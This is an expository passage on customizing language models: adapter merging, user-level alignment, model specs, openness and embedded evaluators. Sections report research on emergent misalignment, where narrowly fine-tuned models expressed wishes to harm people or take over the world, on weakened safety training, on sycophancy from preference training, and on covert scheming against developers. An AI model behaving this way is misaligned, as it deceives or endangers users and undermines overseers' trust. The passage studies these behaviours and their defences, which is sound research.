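Merging LoRA adapters has a further pitfall. Adding the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately gives

$$(B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1$$

The last two terms connect one adapter's patterns to the other's outputs and are part of neither skill. Multiplying each adapter's matrices first and then adding the products avoids these terms, but the result can have twice the rank.

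The number of skills that can be combined depends on the model and on how similar the skills are. Ilharco and colleagues merged image classifiers and kept about 99% of the separate models' accuracy with two tasks, but 91% with eight. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), which also merged up to eight models, found that larger models merge more easily and that the choice of merging method matters little for them. Similarity mattered in the tests by Jiang and colleagues described earlier, where plain averaging did best only on the closely related datasets.

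### Narrow training with broad effects

Changing even a few weights can affect a model's answers on every subject, because all later layers process the output of those weights. For example, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without any warning. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code and had another model judge the answers.

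About 20% of the answers were misaligned, and some expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers was around 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 5% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model that they fine-tuned with a rank-32 adapter. The effect did not appear in models trained on secure code or on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class.

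The 20% rate comes from eight questions selected because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Training data other than insecure code can also cause misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that was trained on wrong advice about car maintenance and suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a direction in the model's hidden state that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this direction caused misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced them. The model probably learned the direction from ordinary training text, so the fine-tuning only had to strengthen it.

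### How small the adapter can be

If the direction already exists, a very small adapter should be enough to strengthen it. Turner and colleagues showed this in 2025 with a single rank-1 adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, such an adapter would have 8,192 weights. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the result in a 14-billion-parameter model trained on risky financial advice.

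The researchers also found that details of the training data can be misleading. Training on 40 examples of safe advice seemed to fix the model's misalignment permanently, since further training on bad advice no longer affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

A smaller adapter can produce more misalignment than a larger one. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code with adapters of different ranks. The rate of misaligned answers was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. In a separate comparison over four training runs, the rate was 3.4% with rank-32 adapters and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. They suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding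 as a separate skill, so strengthening the existing direction is an easier way to lower the loss.

The pattern did not appear in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the figures for different ranks come from one training run each. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the same 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time.

Other models vary just as much. Schreiber and Goldstein trained rank-32 adapters on insecure code for 12 open-weight models and found a consistent effect in only two, both with over 200 billion parameters. Yet in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. A customer therefore can't use an adapter's size, or tests on another model, to predict how far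 the adapter's effects will spread.

### Weakened safety training

Customers can weaken a model's safety training even by fine-tuning it on harmless data. An assistant learns to refuse dangerous requests through earlier fine-tuning, and later changes to the model can partly overwrite what it learned. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 result by Rim and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on harmless data raised the rate of harmful responses in dense models by 6.51%.

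Merging carries the same risk. Hammoud and colleagues showed in 2024 that common merging methods can pass one unsafe model's misalignment on to the merged model. Someone can also publish a harmful adapter on purpose, and none of the 62 serving systems Kliukovkin reviewed addresses how to screen untrusted adapters.

The simplest defence is to train less. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and looked for the last one without significant misalignment. In five of seven affected runs, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the coding task. For GPT-4o, where they couldn't save intermediate copies, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

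Stopping early works less well when the task is to give harmful advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning schedules. No schedule made the model's answers clearly better aligned while letting it learn the data equally well. The misalignment was also harder to separate from the task in Schreiber and Goldstein's medical tests.

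Inoculation prompting instead changes the training data by adding an instruction that asks for the undesired behavior, so the model can learn to show it only when instructed. In Drake and Eberstadt's test on insecure code, this lowered misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero. Schreiber and Goldstein caution that the behavior remains latent and that suitable prompts can bring much of it back.

Another approach is to steer the model away from the misaligned direction during training, but this can increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt used this method while training on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28%.

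Misalignment is sometimes easy to repair after training. OpenAI needed only 120 examples of secure code to bring its insecure-code model back to 0% misaligned answers. Steering the Llama model towards honesty helped less, and more than 20% of its answers were still misaligned.

If the operator has kept the adapter separate, detaching it is a more certain remedy, since it restores the original model and its safety training. A separate adapter also makes side effects easier to measure, because the operator can run the same prompts with and without it. These tests have to go well beyond the adapter's own subject (medicine, for the clinic in the earlier example), since Betley and colleagues found the damage by asking about unrelated matters. As with GRAM's modules, the operator also has to test the combinations that people will use.

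## Aligning a system with its individual user

A clinic that trains an adapter on its own guidelines gives every patient the same assistant, although some patients want to hear every treatment option and others want a single recommendation. User-level alignment would fit the assistant to each patient, within limits that other parties set.

### Why an average can suit few people

To adapt a finished language model to human preferences, developers usually show people several replies to a prompt, ask which one they like best, and train the model to write more replies of that kind. Most methods pool everybody's choices. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a person who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. Suppose both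 groups rate three possible replies out of 10, and training favors the reply with the highest average:

| Reply | Religious users | Secular users | Average if groups are equal | Average if 30% are religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Secular | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Neutral | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

If the groups are equally large, the neutral reply wins, although it is nobody's favorite. If only 30% of users are religious, the secular reply wins, and the religious users get a reply they rate 2. A system with access to each user's preferences could give everyone a reply they rate 9.

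Zhang and colleagues measured how far language models and people differ. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four replies to each. Three of the replies represented the two ends and the middle of a scale of values, such as traditional to secular. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and placed the answers on the same scales.

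People's choices varied widely in every country, but the models' English answers were nearly all secular and favored self-expression over economic and physical security. 59% of people were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any of the models.

Collecting more preferences in the usual way doesn't solve this, because people can only choose among the replies they see. When models wrote four replies independently, the set included a traditional one 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. The researchers used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries.

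### Who has authority over the system

A system that follows its user can still come into conflict with the company that trained the model or the business that deploys it. OpenAI calls the deploying business the developer, and Anthropic calls it the operator. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions in this order:

- Root rules, which come only from the Spec and which nobody can override
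- System rules, which OpenAI can vary, for example by product or by the user's age
- Instructions from the deploying business
- Instructions from the user
- Guidelines, such as the default tone, which give way even to hints in the conversation or the user's history

Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that a revision in October 2026 left this order essentially unchanged. KIberblick (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the new version drops most of the detailed style rules so that style can follow users' preferences more closely.

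According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), truthfulness ranks above style and is a default that yields only to an explicit instruction. In ChatGPT, personalization may not override anything ranked above a guideline. If an assistant remembers that a patient distrusts vaccines, it could choose gentler words, but it should report the same facts. OpenAI encourages other businesses to follow this rule on personalization in their own products but doesn't require it.

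The order also places the business above the user. If a clinic instructs its assistant to recommend only the clinic's own services, a patient who asks for alternatives may not get them unless a higher rule applies. OpenAI expects businesses that restrict users too much to lose them to competitors. But users can only react to restrictions they notice, and OpenAI acknowledges that they may not know what instructions the business has given.

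Anthropic's rules involve the same three parties. *Understanding Principals*, a chapter in an unofficial copy of the rules, gives Anthropic the highest authority. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask the model to respect a business's right to make reasonable product decisions without justifying them, and a user's right to decide matters in their own life. They generally prefer good judgment to strict rules because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, though they accept that judgment is less predictable. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

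### Five ways to represent a user's preferences

The simplest way to tell a system what a user wants is to add text to each prompt, such as instructions the user wrote or memories the system saved from earlier conversations. Under the October 2026 Spec, OpenAI's models should not overgeneralize from such context or let it override the details of a request. Mowshowitz adds that they should work it into their answers silently or naturally when possible. This makes conversations smoother, but users who don't notice that a memory influenced an answer have no reason to correct the memory.

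A provider could instead train an adapter for each user. The rank-16 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 44 million weights, which take up 88 megabytes at two bytes each. Adapters of this size for a million users would take up 88 terabytes.

A personalized reward needs only a few numbers per user. A reward is a function that scores replies, and developers can use it to train a model or to pick the best of several drafts. In this design, all users share the same component rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$, and user $u$ has a personal weight $w_{uk}$ for each:

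$$r_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\, r_k$$

Suppose the clinic's assistant drafts two replies, and three components score them for directness, reassurance and detail. Ana's weights are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and Ben's are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2:

| | Directness | Reassurance | Detail | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 9 | 3 | 5 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| Reply B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

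The system sends Ana reply A and Ben reply B. To learn the weights, it can assume that a user prefers A to B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_u(A) - r_u(B))}}$$

which is 94% for Ana and 4% for Ben, and adjust the weights until these probabilities fit the user's actual choices. Estimating three weights takes far fewer choices than training 44 million.

However, the system can't learn how much a user values a component from a choice between replies that score the same on it. If every draft is secular, it can't learn that a user would value a religious one, so the uniformity that Zhang and colleagues found limits this method too. Weights on the three components above also can't represent Ana's preference for directness about her blood pressure but reassurance about a cancer scan.

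Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, use several models. They fine-tuned six copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on news and social media from the political left, center and right. Each of these community models comments on the user's question, and a main model uses the comments in one of three ways:

- It summarizes all the comments, so that the answer covers a range of reasonable views.
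- It picks the comment that best reflects a value or group the user has named, and bases its answer on that.
- It computes the probabilities of the possible answers once per comment, then averages them according to each community's share of the population. If "yes" gets 90% after the comment from a community of 60% and 20% after the comment from a community of 40%, the result is 62%.

The second mode comes closest to user-level alignment. In one test, the system had to judge whether a given value supports an action, opposes it or could do either. The community models raised ChatGPT's accuracy, averaged over the three answers, from 53.9% to 68.7%, while prompting for diverse perspectives raised it only to 55.5%. When the system had to predict how demographic groups answer opinion surveys, the gain was smaller, from 53.1% to 56.4%. Communities are also a coarse substitute for individuals, since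 no community model matches a user who agrees with the left on wages and the right on religion.

Finally, a concept layer like Steerling-8B's could give users named settings to turn up or down. But nearly all of Steerling-8B's labels describe subject matter, so users couldn't express most of what they value through these settings. Steering a concept can also change parts of the output that its label doesn't describe.

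The five methods give users different degrees of control:

| Method | What a user could inspect | What a user could correct | What a user could take to another provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and memory | The text, if the product shows it | Any sentence | The text |
| Personal adapter | Only its effects, by comparing answers with and without it | No single preference, though the user could delete the whole adapter | The adapter, if the new provider runs the same base model |
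| Personalized reward | The weights, if the components have clear names | Any weight | The weights, if the new provider uses the same components |
| Community models | Their comments | The choice of community | The community models, if their developer publishes them |
| Concept settings | The names and strengths of the known concepts | Any setting | The settings, if the new model has the same concepts |

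Text is the easiest to control in all three respects, so the other methods are worth using only if they serve users noticeably better.

### What users preferred in a blind test

To test personalization, researchers need to know which person gave which rating. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) records this for 1,500 people. They described themselves and the behavior they wanted from AI, then talked with language models from a set of 21 and rated the replies. The dataset has 68,371 ratings, about 46 per person.

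Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 of these people back two years later. Each person discussed four topics with four versions of Llama side by side, without knowing which was which. The first was the original model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers had trained the second on the pooled PRISM preferences of all users. The third had the same training data plus ten learned vectors per user, which are placed in front of the prompt. These vectors are a weighted sum of shared components, as in a personalized reward, but the sum is part of the model's input instead of a score. The fourth received a text containing the user's demographic data, either alone or with a summary of their PRISM data.

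| Version | Chosen for best first reply | Rating out of 100, compared with original | Price users would pay per week, compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – | – |
| Text about the user | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training on pooled data produced three quarters of the gain in ratings. The individual's own data, about 46 ratings on average, added only 1.5 points. The experiment didn't vary the number of ratings, so it doesn't show how much additional ratings would have helped.

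The training data may explain this small difference, which seems to contradict the example of the religious and secular users. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods struggled to learn preferences for traditional or secular values from PRISM because the replies in it were too similar. Pooled training can also adapt to users indirectly, since people with different preferences often ask about different things.

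Users also tended to choose longer replies, and each extra 100 characters in a first reply was associated with 57% higher odds of being chosen. The two trained versions averaged 355 characters, the original 306 and the version with text about the user 262. After adjustment for length, personal training kept a significant advantage over the original model, while the advantage of pooled training shrank more. The version with text about the user no longer ranked significantly below the original. The individual's data may therefore be worth more than the raw difference suggests, and written preferences may be more effective than their last place implies. These preferences were also fairly stable, as 92% of participants agreed that what they had written two years earlier still applied.

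Researchers often test personalization with language models that simulate users, which is much cheaper than using human participants. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. When given the participants' actual conversations, GPT-4o produced average scores for the four versions that were close to the human ones, but it ranked pooled training slightly ahead of personal training. It also picked the individual's favorite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time. Simulated users can therefore show which method is popular overall, but they don't reliably show whether it suits a particular person.

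### Flattery and false beliefs

Training on people's preferences also made the models more sycophantic, meaning they flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Kirk and colleagues had an AI model score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The trained versions scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy than the two versions without this training, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (such as claiming to share the user's experiences), and 0.46 higher on giving specific answers.

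Participants gave higher ratings when any of the three traits was stronger. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher, and each extra point of specificity with a rating 4.9 points higher. Multiplying these figures by the changes in the models gives a rough, correlational estimate, which suggests that sycophancy added about 1.1 points to the trained versions' ratings and specificity about 2.2. The measured increase in sycophancy combines pooled and personal training, so it doesn't show whether personalization makes the problem worse.

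A reward fitted to one person could favor replies that confirm that person's mistaken beliefs. In pooled training, people who know better would tend to rate such replies poorly, but a reward fitted to one person lacks this check. Suppose Ben believes that antibiotics cure colds. An accurate reply scores 9 for accuracy and 2 for agreeing with Ben, while a flattering one scores 3 and 9. If Ben's earlier choices produced weights of 0.2 for accuracy and 0.8 for agreement, the flattering reply gets a total of 7.8 and the accurate one gets 3.4.

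The provider could prevent this by setting a minimum weight for accuracy. With weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for agreement, the accurate reply scores higher, 6.2 to 5.4. Such a minimum would have much the same effect as OpenAI's rule that a user's history may change the tone of an answer but not the facts.

### How much control users should have

Nous Research, a company that publishes open models, wants users to have nearly all the control. In an interview summarized in TWiT's *Building Ethical, User-Aligned AI*, Nous chief executive Jeffrey Quesnelle calls this approach "neutrally aligned" AI. The user decides the model's values and personality, mainly through written instructions and further training. Quesnelle objects that large companies claim to be neutral while building viewpoints and restrictions into their models.

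However, every model has default behavior, and many users will never change it. The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested all leaned the same way by default. Quesnelle also wants AI to make people better and more capable instead of steering their attention for someone else's benefit. If a user asks for constant praise, the model can't both accept that choice of values and make the user more capable.

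User control also doesn't protect third parties. A user may sincerely want help spreading lies about a former partner. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish the people whose instructions Claude should follow from those whose interests it should consider, and don't want Claude to help with defamatory claims about real people. Limits like this have to come from outside the user's settings, as do permissions for dangerous capabilities.

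In July 2026, Thinking Machines made a broader case for customization in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. The company observes that much practical knowledge is local, constantly changing and hard to write down, like a chef's sense of how to improve a recipe. It adds that values also belong to individual people. If a few companies decide the values of all AI, they become targets for anyone who wants power. These companies also use each model to help train the next, so its character carries over. Thinking Machines therefore wants organizations and individuals to train the weights themselves. It argues that prompts change only the surface of a model's behavior, and that a shared model whose core behavior did change with prompts would be easy to attack.

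The blind test supports part of this argument, since training beat prompting. But most of the gain came from other people's preferences, and the prompted version lost partly because its replies were short. Training the weights also has its own risks, such as emergent misalignment. Thinking Machines concedes that people can misuse the power to shape a model, but it promises research on safety without saying what limits it would set. Much of its case is about organizations that own and adapt their models, so an employee or a patient could still end up with a model that follows someone else's values.

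In *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), Kirk, Vidgen and two co-authors proposed a middle position in which governments set the outer limits, companies add their own, and users decide everything within both. OpenAI's order of authority is similar, except that OpenAI writes the outermost rules itself. Government limits bring back the problem of averaging, because people within each country disagree widely about values. This problem matters less for rules against serious harm than for rules about religion or politics.

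Personalization can also reveal things users never chose to disclose. For example, a high weight on religious replies indicates a user's faith. A profile that users can take to another provider could also reach an employer or insurer. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how acceptable they found different sources of personal data. Methods based on preferences people state or ratings they give averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 53.

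Users may also ask for things they would not want on reflection. In a passage of the October 2026 Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, a user is about to send an angry email. The model can point out that the user might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as a decision the user has made. Askell and Carlsmith apply a similar test to reliance on AI. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but if they have said they want to improve, writing all the code for them would be a disservice. Mowshowitz objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for difficult cases.

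Ratings are a poor way to learn what people want on reflection. Participants in the blind test rated each set of conversations right after it ended, often after only a few minutes, so the results don't measure whether the advice helped them later. Written instructions are better for this because a user can write "tell me when I'm wrong" in a calm moment, even if they still give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. Under OpenAI's order of authority, the explicit instruction should count for more than past ratings.

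## What outsiders can inspect and change in open and closed models

A patient who suspects that a clinic's AI assistant favors the clinic's paid services can ask it questions and compare the answers. To find the cause, a researcher would need to read the model's internal activity, switch off parts of it or search its training data. Whether outside researchers can do this depends on what the developer releases.

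### Four degrees of openness

Most people use a model through a service, sending text to a company's servers and getting text back. Some companies also offer hosted fine-tuning, where customers upload examples and the company trains and stores the customized version. With open weights, anyone can download the parameters and run the model themselves. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

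| | Service | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read internal activity | No | No | Yes | Yes, also at earlier stages of training |
| Ablate (switch off) a part | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attach an adapter | No | Only through the company | Yes | Yes |
| Trace an output to training data | Only if the company offers a search | Only if the company offers a search | No, unless the data is public | Yes |
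| Retrain | No | Further training only | Further training only | From the start or from any checkpoint |

Outsiders can learn slightly more from a service than the table suggests. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final matrix of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using only queries. They could not recover the layers below it.

Betley and colleagues studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They could change the model and question it but couldn't inspect its internals. Only OpenAI's researchers could search its hidden states for the cause, so outsiders had to study the mechanism in models with open weights.

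### Olmo 3, a fully open model

Ai2, the institute behind FlexOlmo, released Olmo 3 in 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions in November 2025 and Olmo 3.1 a month later. Ai2 published the weights, the code, checkpoints from every stage of training, and Dolma 3, a collection of about 9.3 trillion tokens. The main training run used roughly 5.9 trillion tokens drawn from this collection.

Publishing training data lets others check a developer's claims. In an interview for Nicoud's *Trustworthy AI*, Ai2's Hanna Hajishirzi said the team had doubted the test scores some companies reported. If the training data is public, anyone can check whether it contains the test questions. Hajishirzi also said that researchers use the checkpoints to observe how a model's knowledge develops.

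Checkpoints also make retraining cheaper. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the main run of the larger model took about

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.9 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. On chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second and rent for $2 an hour, repeating it would cost about $1.6 million. But after the main run, Ai2 trained the model on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text. Someone who wants to change only that text can start from the checkpoint before it and spend about $27,000 on one such run. The checkpoints thus divide the training process into parts that people can redo separately, although the finished network is still monolithic.

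Apertus, a Swiss model from September 2025 with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters, is also fully open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

### How OLMoTrace matches an answer to training text

Ai2's tool OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training text. Searching trillions of tokens for every answer would take too long, so Ai2 builds an index in advance. The index lists every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow, as in a dictionary, so all the places where the text continues with "the elephant in the room" are next to each other.

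To look up a passage, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the passage, and repeats. The first tests used the 4.6 trillion tokens an OLMo 2 model was trained on. A lookup in a list that long takes about $\log_2(4.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 42$ steps.

The program does this from every starting point in the answer, records the longest match, and drops matches that lie inside longer ones. Many of the remaining matches are stock phrases. To filter these out, the program multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products. For example, three tokens that each make up 1% of all text score $10^{-6}$, while three that each occur once in 100,000 tokens score $10^{-15}$ and are more likely to be kept. The program then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how closely their wording fits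 the conversation. In the tests, an average answer of 458 tokens took about 4.5 seconds.

### Why a match does not prove a cause

A match proves that a passage was in the training text. It doesn't prove that the model wrote the passage because of that document. The effect of a document $D$ on an output $y$ is the difference it makes to the output's probability:

$$\text{effect of } D = \log p_{\text{trained with } D}(y) - \log p_{\text{trained without } D}(y)$$

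OLMoTrace calculates neither term. Suppose a model states the Eiffel Tower's height, and the tool finds a travel guide in the training data with the same sentence. If thousands of other pages also state the height, the probability that the model produces the sentence might be 60% with the guide in the training data and 59.9% without it. A page that gives the same fact in different words could affect the probability just as much, but the tool would not find it.

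With a fully open model, anyone with enough computing power can test whether particular training documents caused an answer by removing them and retraining. Doing this for every answer would take too much computation, but researchers can run such tests on smaller models or from a late checkpoint. FlexOlmo makes it possible to test whole datasets with less computation, because deleting the expert trained on a dataset shows what the model does without that data.

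### Open weights with little disclosure

Most developers who publish a model's weights do not publish its training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more broadly. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 indicators, one of which has been whether a company reveals the wages it pays for data labor. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the index team wrote the other six, as Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists:

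| Company and model | Open weights | Who wrote the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Yes | Company | 95 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | No | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba-1.6 | Yes | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | No | Index team | 46 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | No | Company | 41 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | No | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI, o3 | No | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Index team | 32 |
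| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Yes | Index team | 26 |
| Mistral, Mistral Medium 3 | No | Index team | 18 |
| Midjourney, Midjourney V7 | No | Index team | 14 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | No | Index team | 14 |

The five models with open weights have an average score of 50 and the other eight average 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the difference. The median is lower for models with open weights, at 32, than for the rest, at 37. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models outsiders download and modify most, all scored lower than OpenAI. Weights don't show who labeled the data, how much computing power training used or how people use the model, so a company can publish them and still disclose very little.

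Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for the others. This may be because more open companies are more willing to take part, or because companies know of disclosures that outside researchers miss.

Companies' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The 2024 edition used the same indicators as the first but scored 14 companies instead of 10 (*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2024). The 2025 edition added indicators and made several existing ones stricter (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Some of the drop from 58 to 40 therefore reflects a harder test, but the averages alone don't show how much.

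### What closed developers publish

Companies that keep their weights private usually publish a system card with each major model, reporting their own tests of its abilities and behavior. They also publish interpretability research. Outsiders can learn methods from this research, but they can't repeat the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 described earlier because they don't have the model's weights. Companies sometimes release small research models. For example, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could test individual weights in OpenAI's sparse transformer because OpenAI had published it.

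Outside reviewers with more access can find mistakes in a company's own account. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument using some non-public material. It found that a staff survey was too small to provide much evidence and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the published evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence that had since appeared.

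### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders who review only a finished report or model miss much of what happens during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, before release. These risks can also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Publishing the final weights would not reveal how the company used the model internally or what procedures it followed.

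In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require redactions in categories set beforehand, but it decides what falls into them.

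Redactions can leave readers with a conclusion but little evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes work done under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of METR's team judged Anthropic to be improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though rates of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. With such a wide range, readers would want to weigh the evidence themselves. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where they have to trust its judgment.

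OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in November. As quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company assigned each a different task:

- Apollo Research examines whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it.
- METR looks for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire analyzes the models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
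- Transluce reviews the company's tests of alignment.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Under the pilot's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

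Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will have six weeks and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders have no other way to study those models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

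OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce states that its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

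Evaluators embedded in a company can examine monitoring records and unreleased models, which no download would include. But other researchers can't easily repeat their work. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a site where people share models, said that reproducing a test may require the model's weights. Embedded evaluators can also recommend corrections to a model, but the company decides whether to make them.

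Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favor private disclosure, which can't create the trust that public disclosure does.

### O'Reilly's argument about architecture

Even full disclosure might not let outsiders improve a model together. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly has argued since 2004 that participation in a software project depends on its architecture as well as its license. In a 2026 essay, he gives the example of the Apache web server, which stayed small and let anyone add extensions without permission, while Netscape and Microsoft built as many features as they could into their own servers. Within a few years, Apache was by far the most popular web server. The operating system Unix also attracted many contributors despite AT&T's proprietary license, whereas the open-source office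 suite OpenOffice had a monolithic design and never built much of a community.

These examples support a weaker claim than the essay makes. Many universities received the Unix source code under AT&T's license, so contributors could read and change it. The architecture only supplemented that access. OpenOffice had problems besides its design. In 2010, some of its developers started LibreOffice from the same code under independent management, and hundreds of new contributors joined within about a year.

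O'Reilly applies the argument to AI by separating the model from the harness, the software around it that supplies instructions, tools and memory. He worries that companies are moving more of a product's behavior out of editable text and into the weights, where customers cannot change it. He therefore sees open weights as only a starting point and cares more about how easily people can replace one component with another. He sees one hopeful sign in Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets any application connect to any tool or data source.

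The software engineer Addy Osmani told O'Reilly that "almost nobody I work with is tinkering with weights", but that the people he works with constantly rewrite the harness. This is one engineer's impression, but it fits the fact that anyone can read and edit a text file of instructions. A harness can also work with a closed model, so people can make these changes without open weights.

### What communities have built on published models

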